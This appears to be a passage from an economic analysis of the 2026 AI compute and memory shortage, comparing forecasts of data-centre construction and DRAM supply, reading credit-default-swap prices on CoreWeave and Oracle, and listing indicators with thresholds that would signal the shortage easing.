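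SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about buildings. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 43 to 50 GW of new data centres in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW. On the current trend, the chips sold that year will need up to 48 GW. Gerstner's figure is probably too low, because SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 sites. If SemiAnalysis is right, memory and processors could become the main limit in 2027 and 2028. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, but anyone with satellite images can check the construction.

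Sellers of hardware expect the longest shortage:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expectation | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | DRAM prices stabilise around mid-2027 | research |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | DRAM prices fall from early 2028 | research |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | HBM limits AI chips through 2027 | nothing in this market |
| Michael Dell | September 2026 | shortage "probably worse" in 2027 | servers |
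| Samsung | October 2026 | memory short through 2028 | memory |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | memory short through 2030 | memory |

Dell's reason, reported in *Dell CEO Michael Dell* (Burke, 2026), is that models have gone from simple chat to agents in less time than it takes to build a chip factory. That is a good argument about supply in 2027. Dell also says the company sees no sign of customers placing duplicate orders. But companies that sell scarce goods gain when customers fear a long shortage, because those customers sign long contracts at high prices. The memory makers know their own order books better than anyone, so their forecasts for 2027 deserve some weight, but their claims about 2029 and 2030 depend on demand that nobody can see yet. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) draws the same contrast between TrendForce and the manufacturers.

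Forecasters also disagree about whether there is a bubble. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (August 2026) predicted that the shortage would become a surplus. According to Koetsier's *IDC* (2026), the research firm IDC expects a shortage rather than a bubble.

The best evidence for an early glut comes from lenders. In October the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose above 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured debt a year, which an S&P Global analyst calls a general sign of distress. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) gives a latest value of 1,038. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money, that price would imply a default risk of about 17% a year. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that investors have been buying the same insurance on Oracle. A Samsung executive said in November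 that smaller AI cloud companies make up only about 8% of the market. That limits the direct damage if some of them fail, but their failures could still raise borrowing costs for everyone else.

Relief will most likely be slow, with supply staying tight through 2027 and easing in 2028, and rental prices returning to normal around 2029. The main alternative is an early glut, which has perhaps a one in four chance. The shortage would last beyond 2030 only if demand kept exceeding forecasts, as it did in 2026.

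### A shortage can end without a slowdown

The shortage could end before or after compute growth slows. If chip spending stayed flat after 2026 while price-performance kept improving 49% a year, the world's stock of AI compute would still grow 1.9× in 2027, 1.7× in 2028 and 1.6× in 2029. By the end of 2029, it would be more than five times as large as at the end of 2026. Growth would have slowed from 2.7×, but chips would be easy to rent if demand growth slowed even more. You similarly argues that slower growth in frontier developers' compute would not put a "wall" in front of AI progress, because chips would keep improving and developers could still train new models.

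Slower growth in supply can also make a shortage worse. If builders complete only Gerstner's 25 GW in 2027, the stock grows about 1.8× instead of 2.5×. With demand and efficiency as in the slow relief scenario, rents would reach twice their normal level by the end of the year. So if AI companies add fewer chips, that doesn't necessarily mean they want fewer.

### Signs that the shortage is easing

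A market in future rents would give a running forecast, but US regulators have yet to approve one. The exchange operator CME had hoped to launch futures on GPU rents as early as October, according to Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. Until then, analysts can watch these signs:

| Sign | Latest value | Threshold for easing |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on 12-month B200 contracts | up 22% in six months | down more than 18% in six months |
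| Wait for 20,000 GB300s | two to three months | under one month |
| Hourly price of 3–6-month contracts ÷ five-year contracts | 2 to 4 | below 1.3 |
| DRAM contract prices | forecast to rise 10–15% this quarter | two quarterly falls in a row while volumes rise |
| Spending on tokens | up 8% in November | under 4% a month for six months |
| Stricter usage limits at busy hours | introduced by Anthropic in March | none at any large developer for three months |

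The first threshold is the fall that better chips alone would cause, so only a steeper fall shows that the market is loosening. The thresholds for waiting times, contract prices and usage limits are judgements, while the spending threshold is calculated from growth rates. If capacity grows 2.5× a year and normal rents fall by a third each year, spending at normal rents grows about 1.7× a year, or 4% a month. If spending grows more slowly than that, rents are pushed down towards normal.

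Token counts would be misleading here. Paid use of large models rose 79% in November while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending therefore rose only 8%, after rising 40% in October. Even at 8% a month, spending would grow 2.5× in a year, well above the threshold, though one month is weak evidence of a trend.

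No single sign is enough to show that the shortage is over, because a large tenant giving up its chips can lower rents for a few weeks. If rents and waiting times both stay past their thresholds for six months, the shortage is probably over. Falling rents suggest that supply has caught up if spending is still growing quickly. If spending has stalled and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt has passed 1,000 basis points, rents are more likely falling because of a loss of funding.
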